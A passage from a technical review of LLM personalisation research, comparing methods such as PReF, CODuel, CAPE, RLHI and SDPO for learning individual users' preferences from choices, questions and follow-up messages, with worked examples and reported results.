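Once the user has answered enough questions, the system can stop writing the second answer. It doesn't need data from other users, but the network has to learn each person's taste from scratch.

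GPT-4o simulated all the users in this study, each wanting answers that were as creative, verbose, concise or uplifting as possible. A separate reward model rated the answers. T-POP scored on average 14.7% higher than AMULET, which also steers an unchanged model but doesn't learn from the user's choices. The gain was 28% with one language model, 20% with another and less than 1% with the third, Llama 3.1. In a test of conciseness with Llama, the score rose from 0.39 without personalisation to 0.56 after five choices with T-POP and 0.63 after ten, but AMULET scored 0.67 without any user choices. T-POP also took 23 seconds per request, about twice as long as AMULET.

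In one check, Qu and colleagues reversed some of the simulated user's choices at random and trained the network for 100 rounds. When half of the choices are reversed, the feedback is random, so the network should learn nothing about the user. But it scored 0.610, compared with 0.656 for clean feedback and 0.451 for an untrained network. Some of that gain may be luck, but it suggests that much of the improvement in this test didn't come from learning what the user wanted.

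Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, measure directly what learning costs the user. Their simulated students each ask a tutor 24 questions. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a short cheat sheet, and the student chooses between the two answers. The cost, called regret, counts both answers:

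regret = 2 × value of the best answer − value of answer A − value of answer B

Suppose the best answer scores 0.9 for the student, the second best 0.8 and another 0.4. Showing the best and the worst of these gives a regret of 0.5, while showing the top two gives 0.1. No system can avoid that 0.1, because it has to show two different answers. The researchers therefore subtract it and compare the remainder with the regret from random pairs.

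Their method, CODuel, builds a statistical model of how tastes vary among the students who have finished, uses it as a first guess about the next student, and updates the guess after every choice. The table gives the percentage of avoidable regret that each method removed, relative to random pairs, for three groups of new students asking about new topics.

| Method | Eight new profiles | 350 students with mixed traits | 350 students with added quirks |
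|---|---|---|---|
| Learning each student separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Best competing method | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed weights for each student, known in advance | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Most of CODuel's advantage came from its model of the population, and almost none came from how it chose questions. CODuel can show a worse pair now if the student's choice is likely to improve later answers, but this reduced avoidable regret by only 0.5% compared with always showing the two best guesses, a difference that could be due to chance. PReF's rule made questions more than twice as informative, but its tests didn't account for the harm of showing a poor response. When that harm matters, it may be better to show two promising answers and learn what one can from the choice.

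A language model also simulated all of these students. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. The model agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and with the other 73%, slightly more often than the two agreed with each other. This supports the model's interpretation of the profiles, but it doesn't show that real students have such tastes or that they keep them for 24 questions. Puech and colleagues add that students may not learn most from the style they prefer.

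### Borrowing from similar users

CODuel's results suggest that a new user's first few answers are more useful when combined with what other people wanted. PReF shares base functions between users but estimates each new user's weights separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* criticises PReF for this and for reducing a person to a single best estimate. PReF uses its uncertainty to choose questions but not to score responses. The paper proposes representing a person as a range of possible tastes and comparing that range with preference styles learned from everyone.

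*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses other people's preferences more directly, to score responses. Its reward model is a language model that reads some of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the present situation, writes scoring criteria and then rates each response. The researchers sort users into 50 groups with similar preferences. To score a response, the system can produce several ratings based on the user's own history and others based on similar users in the same group, then combine the averages.

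The researchers tested P-GenRM on real people's choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now Arena), after selecting users whose preferences left room for personalisation. On PRISM, an ordinary reward model predicted 63.3% of choices. P-GenRM predicted 65.3% with a single rating, and 68.1% with 16 ratings from the user's own history and eight from similar users. The corresponding figures on Chatbot Arena were 67.2%, 72.7% and 75.9%.

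Ratings from similar users contributed little to this improvement. On PRISM, eight ratings from the user's own history predicted 65.8% of choices, and replacing four of them with ratings from similar users raised this to 66.2%. The difference on Chatbot Arena was even smaller. Ratings from eight similar users alone predicted 57.7% of choices on PRISM, worse than the ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences remain highly specific to the individual, even within a group.

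Borrowing data from earlier users can do harm if the new user isn't like them. When Puech and colleagues simulated students who had nothing in common, using earlier students' data increased avoidable regret by 13%. CODuel guards against this by checking whether its population model predicts completed students' choices better than learning each student separately does. If it doesn't, CODuel ignores the population model. With this check, avoidable regret was about the same as without borrowing. But the check measures average performance, so CODuel can keep using the population model even when the next student is unlike all the earlier ones.

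### A taste that the base functions miss

Suppose PReF's base functions cover only warmth and brevity, and a new user cares only whether a response cites its sources. If sources are equally common in warm, blunt, short and long responses, PReF will estimate both weights near zero, as if the user had no preferences. If responses with sources tend to be longer, PReF will estimate that the user prefers long responses, and may then give them long responses without sources.

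Asking more questions doesn't reveal the mistake, because the uncertainty matrix depends on which questions the person answered and the probabilities PReF now predicts for those answers, but not on whether the answers match the predictions. Seemingly random answers reduce uncertainty fastest, since p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, so PReF becomes most confident about the people it describes worst. In the example with a penalty of 1, four evenly split answers about warmth reduce the uncertainty for that weight from 1 to 0.50, while four choices of the warm response reduce it only to 0.56.

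This may have happened in the human study. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that some volunteers were nearly indifferent because the base functions covered only a few attributes, none of which mattered much to them.

Restrictions on the weights can also stop a model from representing some people. *LoRe* requires the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. With one base function, it gives everyone the same ranking, so it can't represent a person who dislikes what others like. On simulated users with opposing tastes, LoRe's accuracy with one function was 51%, compared with 89% for the method that allowed negative weights. With two functions, LoRe caught up.

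Adding base functions helps only if the training data contains people who care about a feature the existing functions don't capture, and responses that differ on that feature. Each extra function also adds a weight to estimate. On the PRISM-based data, with 40 answers per new user, accuracy improved little beyond six functions. Some people's conflicting wishes also don't fit a weighted sum.

A collector could set aside some of a new user's answers and check whether the estimated weights predict them, but a reliable check takes many answers. Guessing would get at least 12 out of 15 right only 2% of the time, so a score of 12 would be reasonable evidence that the weights work. But weights that predict each choice correctly 73% of the time would score at least 12 only 39% of the time. Pooling such checks across users to find out how many people the base functions fail is easier than identifying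 each of those people.

### One careless answer

With so few questions, one mistaken answer can affect what PReF infers. Suppose the panicking speaker from the earlier example strongly prefers warm responses but accidentally clicks the blunt one in the first comparison. The table shows what PReF would infer from different sets of answers about warmth, again with a penalty of 1 and pairs that differ by 1 on warmth alone.

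| Choices about warmth | Estimated weight | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | −0.40 | 0.81 |
| Warm | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Blunt, warm | 0 | 0.67 |
| Warm, warm | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Blunt, warm, warm | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Warm, warm, warm | 0.88 | 0.62 |

After the slip, PReF estimates that the person prefers blunt responses, with as much certainty as if they had answered correctly, so it moves on to brevity. When it returns to warmth and receives the opposite answer, the estimate goes to zero. The two contradictory answers leave slightly less uncertainty than two consistent ones would, so PReF is a little less likely to ask about warmth next, although a contradiction ought to be a reason to ask again. Even after a third answer, the estimated weight for warmth is only a third of what it would have been without the slip.

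PReF may ask too few questions to recover from a mistaken answer. In the human study, it used 15 questions to estimate the weights of what were probably eight base functions, or about two questions per weight. A question can concern several functions at once, but then a mistaken answer affects all of their weights. Volunteers could at least choose neither response, so those with no preference didn't have to answer at random.

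In an online system, a mistaken choice also affects which answers the user sees next. T-POP's first answer follows the current estimate closely and its second follows it partly, so both may now be blunt. The user can then correct the mistake only if one answer is noticeably warmer than the other.

Qu and colleagues tested whether the timing of such errors matters by reversing 60% of the simulated user's choices during one third of the 100 rounds. The final score was 0.645 when the errors came early, 0.643 in the middle and 0.656 late. These differences are tiny, but after early errors the system still had 66 rounds in which to recover. A ten-question sign-up quiz offers no such opportunity, so its designer might use one question to repeat an early one in different words. If the two answers disagree, the system can ask a third time before relying on either.

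## How specific the questions should be: CAPE

PReF shows new users pairs of responses and infers what they like from their choices. A quiz can also ask about preferences directly, such as how much detail someone wants in an explanation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* describes CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), a method that asks a few such questions and predicts the person's other preferences from the answers.

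### Three levels of record

*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether brownies would be okay for a school's cake drive. One response is a short, encouraging yes. The other adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. A person who chooses the short one may like brief answers, like its friendlier tone, or already know about the packaging.

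A collector can record only which response a person prefers, ask for the reason too, or skip the responses and ask about a specific criterion for a specific task.

| Record | Example | What the person has to do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | Picked the short answer about brownies | Read both responses and click | Any later request, if the program guesses correctly why they chose it |
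| Choice with a reason | "I only wanted a yes or no" | Also write a sentence | Requests where the same reason holds |
| Stated value | Wants detail at level 2 of 5 for baking questions | Answer a short question without reading any responses | That criterion and that kind of task |

Choosing between two long responses can take longer than answering a question about detail, because the person has to read both. If they choose without giving a reason, the program also has to infer which difference mattered, which is why PReF needs 10 to 20 choices. Written reasons, like those in Community Alignment, narrow this down but still need interpreting. A stated value needs little interpretation, but it covers only one criterion, and a person may have views on several for each task.

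### Why raters disagree

A bare choice would be enough if people mostly disagreed about the same few things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Not counting cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, raters disagreed on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

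| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the remaining disagreements concerned refusals, especially in MultiPref. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the sorting required judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 disagreements from each dataset, they agreed only moderately. Even so, most disagreements came from response style or from requests with more than one reasonable interpretation, and comparatively few came from mistakes.

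Disagreements about style and about unclear requests call for different questions. If people disagree about length, a program can ask how long they like answers to be. But one prompt in HelpSteer2 was unclear. It told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A rater who prefers the command prompt may just have understood the request that way. If a personalisation program treats this choice as a lasting preference, it may later give the person computer code when they want an explanation.

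Reward models trained only on raters' choices don't show which pairs raters disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models favoured one response about as strongly on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's vote. In principle, split votes should lead a model to give the two responses similar scores. Using the size of the score gap to identify disputed pairs worked slightly worse than chance. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, reaching 0.58 to 0.65 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, but they still missed many disagreements.

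### Inferring the reason behind a choice

Collectors who have only people's choices can use a language model to guess the reasons for them. Balepur and colleagues gave models a prompt and two responses and asked for a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer a particular one. They call this persona inference. In the brownie example, a model described the user who would prefer the short answer as someone who values simplicity and direct answers, and the user who would prefer the longer one as a practical person who wants to know about logistics.

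To check the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4o read each one and pick the response that such a user would prefer. GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time when Llama 3.1 405B wrote the descriptions. GPT-4o's picks matched a PhD student's 86% of the time.

This test shows that a description could explain a choice, but the rater may have had another reason. Llama was almost as good at explaining the responses that raters rejected, with accuracy 6 percentage points lower. A PhD student who rated 80 descriptions found both kinds plausible, though the ones for rejected responses seemed to apply to fewer people. The choice alone is weak evidence of the rater's reason if a model can write a convincing reason for either choice.

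The descriptions can still be useful for training, because a model can learn to follow a description whether or not it fits the original rater. Balepur and colleagues added descriptions to existing preference data and trained a small Llama model on it. Ten people then wrote their own descriptions and judged that this model followed them better than one trained on the choices alone. The guessed descriptions were least accurate for memory aids for learning vocabulary, where it is hard to tell from the text why one works for someone. For subjective tasks like this, the researchers suggest asking raters for their reasons.

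*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) found that it is hard to guess a person's background and preferences even from several of their choices. The researchers had GPT-4 choose responses on behalf of 50 famous people. A smaller model, Zephyr, read a sample of each person's questions and preferred responses, without the name, and wrote two paragraphs about their background and preferences. The researchers compared these with descriptions that GPT-4 wrote knowing the name. On a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1, Zephyr's text scored 0.23 against the right person's description and 0.22 against a random person's. When GPT-4 made the guesses instead, its text scored 0.29 and 0.26. Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning, but gaps this small suggest that the guesses contained little about the individual.

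### How CAPE chooses its questions

CAPE avoids this guesswork by asking users about criteria such as conversational tone, formal definitions or humour. Users rate each criterion from 1 (strongly want to avoid) to 5 (strongly want), or say they have no preference. Asking about every criterion would take too long, so CAPE asks about only some and uses earlier users' answers to fill in the rest.

Before meeting a new user, the program learns from complete profiles, in which earlier users' preferences on all the relevant criteria are known. It looks for preferences that tend to occur together. People who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too. One version of CAPE represents these patterns as a few hidden types of user. Suppose there are two equally common types:

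| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of wanting high detail | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of wanting worked examples | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Before any questions, the chance that a new user wants worked examples is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The program then asks about detail and updates its estimate of the user's type with Bayes' rule:

P(type given the answer) ∝ P(answer given the type) × P(type)

If the user wants high detail, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for type A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for type B. Dividing each by their total of 0.50 gives an 80% chance of type A. The chance that the user wants worked examples is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, even though the program hasn't asked about them. If the user did not want high detail, this chance would fall to 0.42.

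The calculation assumes that the two preferences are related only through a person's type. It also allows for people who don't fit the pattern. If the user wants high detail but then turns down worked examples, the chance that they are type A drops from 80% to 36%.

To choose a question, the program can calculate each question's information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the type. With two equally likely types, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Either answer about detail would leave one type 80% likely, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.28 bits. A question about worked examples would leave 0.81 bits after a yes, which has a 60% chance, and 0.54 bits after a no. The weighted average is 0.70 bits, so the gain is 0.30 bits. The program should therefore ask about worked examples first.

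CAPE can also follow a simpler rule and ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. In this example, it would ask about detail first, because the chances are 50% each way, compared with 60% and 40% for worked examples.

Information gain undervalues questions about preferences that are unrelated to the others. Suppose half the people of each type like humour. Asking someone about humour then reveals nothing about their type, so the question has zero information gain and the program leaves it until last. But the program can only find out whether someone likes humour by asking, because no other answer helps predict it.

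The main version of CAPE in the experiments predicts each preference from the user's other answers, without using types. It uses linear regression, which multiplies each input by a learned number and adds the results. With 15 criteria per task, each prediction needs 29 learned numbers. Each of the other 14 criteria needs two, one for whether the program has asked about it and one for the answer, and the remaining number is a constant. For about 400 criteria, the total is roughly 12,000 learned numbers, compared with 8 billion in the language models tested against CAPE.

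### Five questions for simulated users

The researchers tested CAPE on problems in medicine, competition mathematics, social reasoning and common sense. The problems and simulated users came from a benchmark that *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) introduced. Each of the four domains had 100 problems, with 50 users per problem. CAPE considered 15 criteria for each problem, and a user typically cared about two to four of them. It could ask five questions, which the users answered briefly without volunteering anything more.

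GPT-4.1 then wrote a response using the predicted preferences and judged how well the response matched the user's true preferences. On the researchers' scale, a generic response scores 0% and a response written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100%.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama told to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
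| Llama trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored 80.8% after asking five questions, compared with 68.5% for a model trained by reinforcement learning that also asked five. A baseline that assumed every user had average preferences scored 75.5% without asking anything. CAPE's questions therefore added about 5 points. Its lead over reinforcement learning is a poor measure of their value, because the reinforcement learning model scored below the baseline.

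The choice of questions also mattered less than what CAPE inferred from the answers. When it picked questions at random, its responses scored only about 0.01 lower on the judge's five-point scale, so the better selection rules saved roughly one question. But when the researchers removed the learned connections between preferences, performance stayed close to the average-preferences baseline however many questions CAPE asked. Only two to four of the 15 criteria are relevant, so most questions concern something the user doesn't care about, and CAPE has to learn from indirect evidence.

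Reinforcement learning is harder because the model gets a single score at the end of each conversation, which doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 criteria to choose from, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. The trained model mostly asked a fixed list of questions. On mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers. When two users gave different answers to a question, CAPE asked them different next questions 39% to 62% of the time.

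In one example, a casual user and a formal user both asked why someone might walk to work. CAPE asked about humour next if the user wanted a conversational tone, as the casual user did, and about formal definitions if the user rejected one, as the formal user did. CAPE found all three of each user's main preferences, while the reinforcement-learning model found one of the casual user's and none of the formal user's.

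CAPE's advantage depends on having complete profiles to learn from. Language models generated the profiles used here, so CAPE learned the connections those models wrote into their personas. A company would have to collect complete profiles from real people, who would each need to answer questions about all 15 or so criteria for a task, before new users could answer fewer.

### When a chatbot writes its own questions

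Most chatbots have no such model of the population, but a developer can tell them to ask about a user's preferences before answering. Li and colleagues tried this with 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of problems. Each model answered once without personal information, once after asking up to five questions, and once with the user's full preferences in its instructions.

Asking questions produced responses that matched users' preferences worse than generic responses did in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%). The share of individual conversations that went wrong could be different, and some of the losses were tiny. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

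The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Those that asked more tended to match users' preferences better. When the researchers made models ask two, four or eight questions, responses to social and common-sense problems improved, but responses to mathematics and science problems got worse.

Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems without personal information, 61.8% when they received the full preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the drop occurred even when the models didn't have to ask, so it came from trying to satisfy the preferences. For example, a model that has to avoid calculus for a beginner may need a method that it applies less reliably. Collecting more specific preferences can therefore make answers worse if the model can't satisfy them and still solve the problem.

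### Each new task is partly a new cold start

A person may want different things from different tasks, which is one reason to tie preferences to a task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* gives the example of someone who wants rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology. Suppose this person rates rigour 5 out of 5 for mathematics and 1 for biology. A general profile that averaged these ratings would record 3, which suits neither subject. A profile based only on mathematics would record 5, the opposite of what the person wants in biology. PReF has the same problem because its weights are fixed.

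A person's preference can depend on the situation as much as the subject. Li and colleagues describe a woman who wants technical terms when she studies for a medical exam but plain language when she has a medical emergency. She might ask the same question both times, so even a preference recorded specifically for medical questions would be too general.

A long-standing user can therefore be like a new user when a task involves criteria or situations that their earlier answers didn't cover. The system can still use what it has learned about other people. CAPE's tests used problems that weren't in its training data, but many of the criteria were familiar.

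These examples don't show how often people's preferences change between tasks. *PrefDisco* gave each simulated user a separate set of preferences for every problem, so the variation was built in. It is also hard to say which criteria are relevant to a task, and three human annotators agreed only moderately when they labelled them. Asking about every task separately would take far more questions, and many would be unnecessary if a person's taste for humour, for example, is the same across tasks. Asking a small group of people about the same criteria for several tasks would show which preferences need to be recorded separately for each task.

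### Starting without earlier users

A new product has no earlier users to learn from. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) proposes asking a language model what a new user is likely to want and treating the answer as a first guess.

The method has a model estimate amounts with a practical meaning, because a model has no basis for choosing a bare weight such as 0.7. For a Swiss traveller choosing between trains and a car, the model estimates how many francs the person would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, an extra minute of travel counts as much as an extra half franc on the fare. The program converts these estimates into weights and uses them to predict choices with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. It then updates the weights with Bayes' rule as the person makes real choices.

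Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on surveys and travel records about transport, cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, it predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a program with no initial information. But on three of the seven datasets, this advantage disappeared after a single observed choice.

To estimate how much survey data the guesses were worth, the researchers fitted a standard population model to surveys of different sizes and found the size at which it began to predict better than the language model. Measured by the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models, that size was about 6 to 40 users. Measured by the share of choices predicted correctly, it was at most about 6 users, except on beer, where it was about 65.

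Most of this value came from the model's knowledge of the task. On four of the seven datasets, giving it the person's age, income and other characteristics lowered the accuracy of its first guesses. The model was also far too confident. The researchers asked it for a plausible range around each amount, and had to make those ranges about 16 times wider before the program could learn from real choices at a reasonable speed. Ford and colleagues found that models give inconsistent prices for the same person, which is a further reason to treat such amounts as rough.

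None of the datasets concerns chatbot responses. People can weigh the cost of a train ticket against an hour of their time, but a warmer tone has no obvious monetary value. For credit cards, where the public data disguised the actual terms, the model rated each feature from −100 to 100, and a developer could have a model rate the qualities of a response in the same way. If the results for chatbot responses are similar, a company could start with a language model's guesses and replace them after surveying a few dozen people.

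### Whether people can state what they want

The main objection to asking about criteria is that people may not know, or be able to express, what they would choose. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog et al., 2023) cites earlier findings that people subscribe to certain podcasts but listen to others, and that those who intend to eat healthily often don't. Similarly, someone might ask for rigorous explanations because they want to be someone who reads them, then consistently choose the short, intuitive ones.

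Some evidence from chatbots supports this objection. PRISM participants' survey answers were only weakly related to what they said had mattered in their conversations. In PReF's simulated test, five comparisons were a better guide than participants' written instructions.

CAPE's experiment can't answer the objection, because its simulated users looked up their answers in the same profiles the judge used for scoring. They could never misunderstand a question, give an aspirational answer or dislike a response that matched what they had asked for. The researchers acknowledge that real users' preferences may be noisy, inconsistent or changing.

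Sanner and colleagues found more encouraging results with real people and films. They asked each person to describe the films they liked and disliked, name five examples of each, and then rate 40 other films. A language model that saw only the written description made recommendations competitive with those of standard systems that used the named films. But the researchers designed the study to keep the descriptions and the named films consistent, partly by asking people to describe their tastes again after naming films. Most people also have years of practice at discussing films, while few have thought about how abstract they like an explanation to be.

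A fixed list of criteria can also omit what someone cares about. Tang and colleagues argue that no list could cover all personal preferences, giving the example of liking basketball more than tennis. Someone can reveal this preference by choosing a response that uses a basketball analogy, even if no question asks about sport. A quiz could therefore combine direct questions with choices between responses. If someone asks for high detail, the next question can show them a detailed response and a short one to the same prompt. If they choose the short one, the system should ask why before it stores either answer.

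## Collecting preferences on the model's own answers: RLHI and SDPO

People may use a chatbot for years after a one-time sign-up quiz, while its developer keeps replacing the model. Their preference data can then go out of date even if their tastes never change. Suppose someone rejected several answers last year because the model padded them with disclaimers. If the current model no longer does that, those comparisons won't help the developer find out what annoys the person now.

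Old comparisons also don't reliably predict how a rater would judge new kinds of answer. Suppose the responses to the panicking speaker ranged from blunt to fairly warm, and a rater always chose the warmer one. The reward model learns to score warmth highly, and training makes the language model warmer until it gushes about how brave the speaker is. Nobody has rated a response like that, so its high score is an extrapolation. If the developer collects new comparisons on the model's current answers, the rater can reject the gushing one.

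These are the main reasons for wanting on-policy data, but such data contains only what the model already writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes the trade-off. Responses from elsewhere can teach a model things it wouldn't reliably write on its own, while training on its own responses can correct what it actually does.

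### When other responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that on-policy data, which developers generally favour, can make a model worse. They trained three small models with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in two rounds. In each round, a model learned from either pairs of its own new responses or existing pairs in UltraFeedback. Both kinds of pair used prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model called PairRM picked the preferred response in every pair. They then measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers, correcting for length.

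| Model | Before training | Existing, then existing | Existing, then own | Own, then existing | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 24.6% | 27.8% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 44.5% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 8.1% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.4% | 4.9% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best when it started with the existing responses and then switched to its own. Phi-2 barely improved under any arrangement, and one round on its own responses lowered its win rate from 5.8% to 4.2%.

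Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so it learns more from a varied set of other responses. Once it writes good responses regularly, the quality of the training responses matters more than their variety.

To test this, they also trained Zephyr on Llama 3's responses, which were better than the existing ones but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did, while the existing ones raised it by 12.7. In the second round, after Zephyr had trained on the existing responses, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points and more of the existing ones added only 3.0. Quality and variety therefore explain much of the difference, although Zephyr's own responses added even more in the second round, at 12.5 points.

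The researchers also propose a test for choosing between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's own responses with the existing ones. The developer should train on the existing responses if they win more often, and on the model's own if they don't. This rule picked the better data for eight of the nine starting points in the table's experiments.

PairRM made all the choices by a single fixed standard, so the study doesn't show what works best for personalisation. A strong chatbot might pass the test on average but fail it for someone whose wishes it rarely satisfies.

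### Turning follow-up messages into comparisons

People often react to an answer without being asked to rate it, for example by writing "Could you provide more details?" *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which uses such messages as training data.

The starting data was WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. GPT-4o sorted the users' messages by type. About 27% repeated or refined a request in a way that gave feedback on the previous answer, while only 1% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages gave feedback of this kind.

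In one version of RLHI, user-guided rewrites, the model uses these follow-up messages to revise its earlier answers. Each revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. The other version, user-based rewards, handles requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 answers to a user's request, a reward model scores them for that user, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair.

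Both versions also use the user's long-term history. A language model summarises past conversations in a persona, such as a note that the user likes answers with statistics. Training prompts include this persona, so the model learns to connect such descriptions with the answers those users want.

Neither version records a choice between two answers. With rewrites, Jin and colleagues assume that the user would have preferred the revision, which the user never saw. They also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, because they didn't want to train on ChatGPT's output. A user's complaint about one answer could therefore be paired with a different answer that didn't have the same fault.

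To test RLHI, the researchers set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The table shows how often the new answers won when the tested model had a persona in its prompt.

| Training | Better suited to the persona | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B) | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
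| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Most of the overall improvement didn't depend on information about the user's preferences. Rewards that ignored the persona raised the overall win rate by 17 points, and using the persona added 4 more. For rewrites, giving the model the feedback added about 8 points.

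Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard low-quality examples, and without this step the rewrites improved the model by only 2.5 points instead of 23.4. But the noise they describe includes feedback that goes against common expectations, and filtering it out may also remove evidence of the unusual tastes that personalisation is meant to serve.

The researchers also trained one model on a few interactions from each of 1,268 users and another on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users. The model trained on the larger group was better, which fits the earlier theoretical argument for recruiting many people.

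In a small human study, ten participants each judged 50 randomly chosen turns and preferred the trained models to the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time. However, the turns came from other people's conversations. The WildChat users were real, but they never used the trained models, so the study doesn't show whether RLHI satisfies the people it learns from. Jin and colleagues expect larger gains if a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, but they didn't test this.

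### Learning from hindsight

RLHI has to generate a better answer before it can train on a complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the user's next message to determine which parts of the model's answer to make more or less likely.

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only yes or no. SDPO then does the following:

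1. It records how likely the model was to write each token of its answer.
2. It adds the user's complaint to the original prompt, as a hint about what the user will say later.
3. It calculates how likely the same model would be to write each token of the same answer given this hint.
4. It makes tokens more likely if their probability rose with the hint, and less likely if it fell.

The signal for each token is a logarithm:

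signal = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

Suppose the model had a 60% chance of writing a comma after "YES", and the complaint lowers this to 6%. The comma's signal is log(0.1), or −2.3, so training discourages the comma and the sentence that follows it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 50% to 60%, its signal is +0.18, so training slightly encourages it. The model gradually learns to write what it would have written if it had known the user's reaction.

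A follow-up unrelated to the answer should barely change these probabilities. In one example, a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, and the signals are close to zero. If the user instead asks for a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative signals. The method relies on the model understanding the follow-up, and Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that weaker models benefit less because they interpret follow-ups less reliably.

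The researchers first trained general models on about 14,000 real WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, raised its win rate against reference answers from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B went from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The WildChat conversations were off-policy because the users were talking to older versions of ChatGPT.

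The personalisation tests were on-policy, but all the users were simulated. In the main test, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B played the user and also judged the results. After 50 interactions (each one answer and the user's reply), the SDPO-trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, rising to more than 95% after 200. This matched or exceeded the results from telling the original model what the user wanted.

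In another test, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, from concise and casual answers to detailed and professional ones. The model quickly unlearned the old style and adopted the new one. In a third test, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, a model learned three compatible preferences one after another: no emojis, less filler praise, and direct answers with little formatting. It kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones.

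The model would probably learn more slowly from real users than from the simulated user, which commented on every answer and was told to mention only the preferences in its profile. In WildChat, about 27% of messages gave feedback, so a typical user would need to send about 190 messages to give feedback 50 times, and much of that feedback would concern facts or missing content. SDPO also changes the model's parameters, so a company would have to store a separate set of changes for each person.

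The reversal test involved a single, permanent change. Someone who wants brief answers at work and detailed ones at home would keep switching between the two, and a model that quickly unlearns old preferences might often be adapted to the wrong setting.

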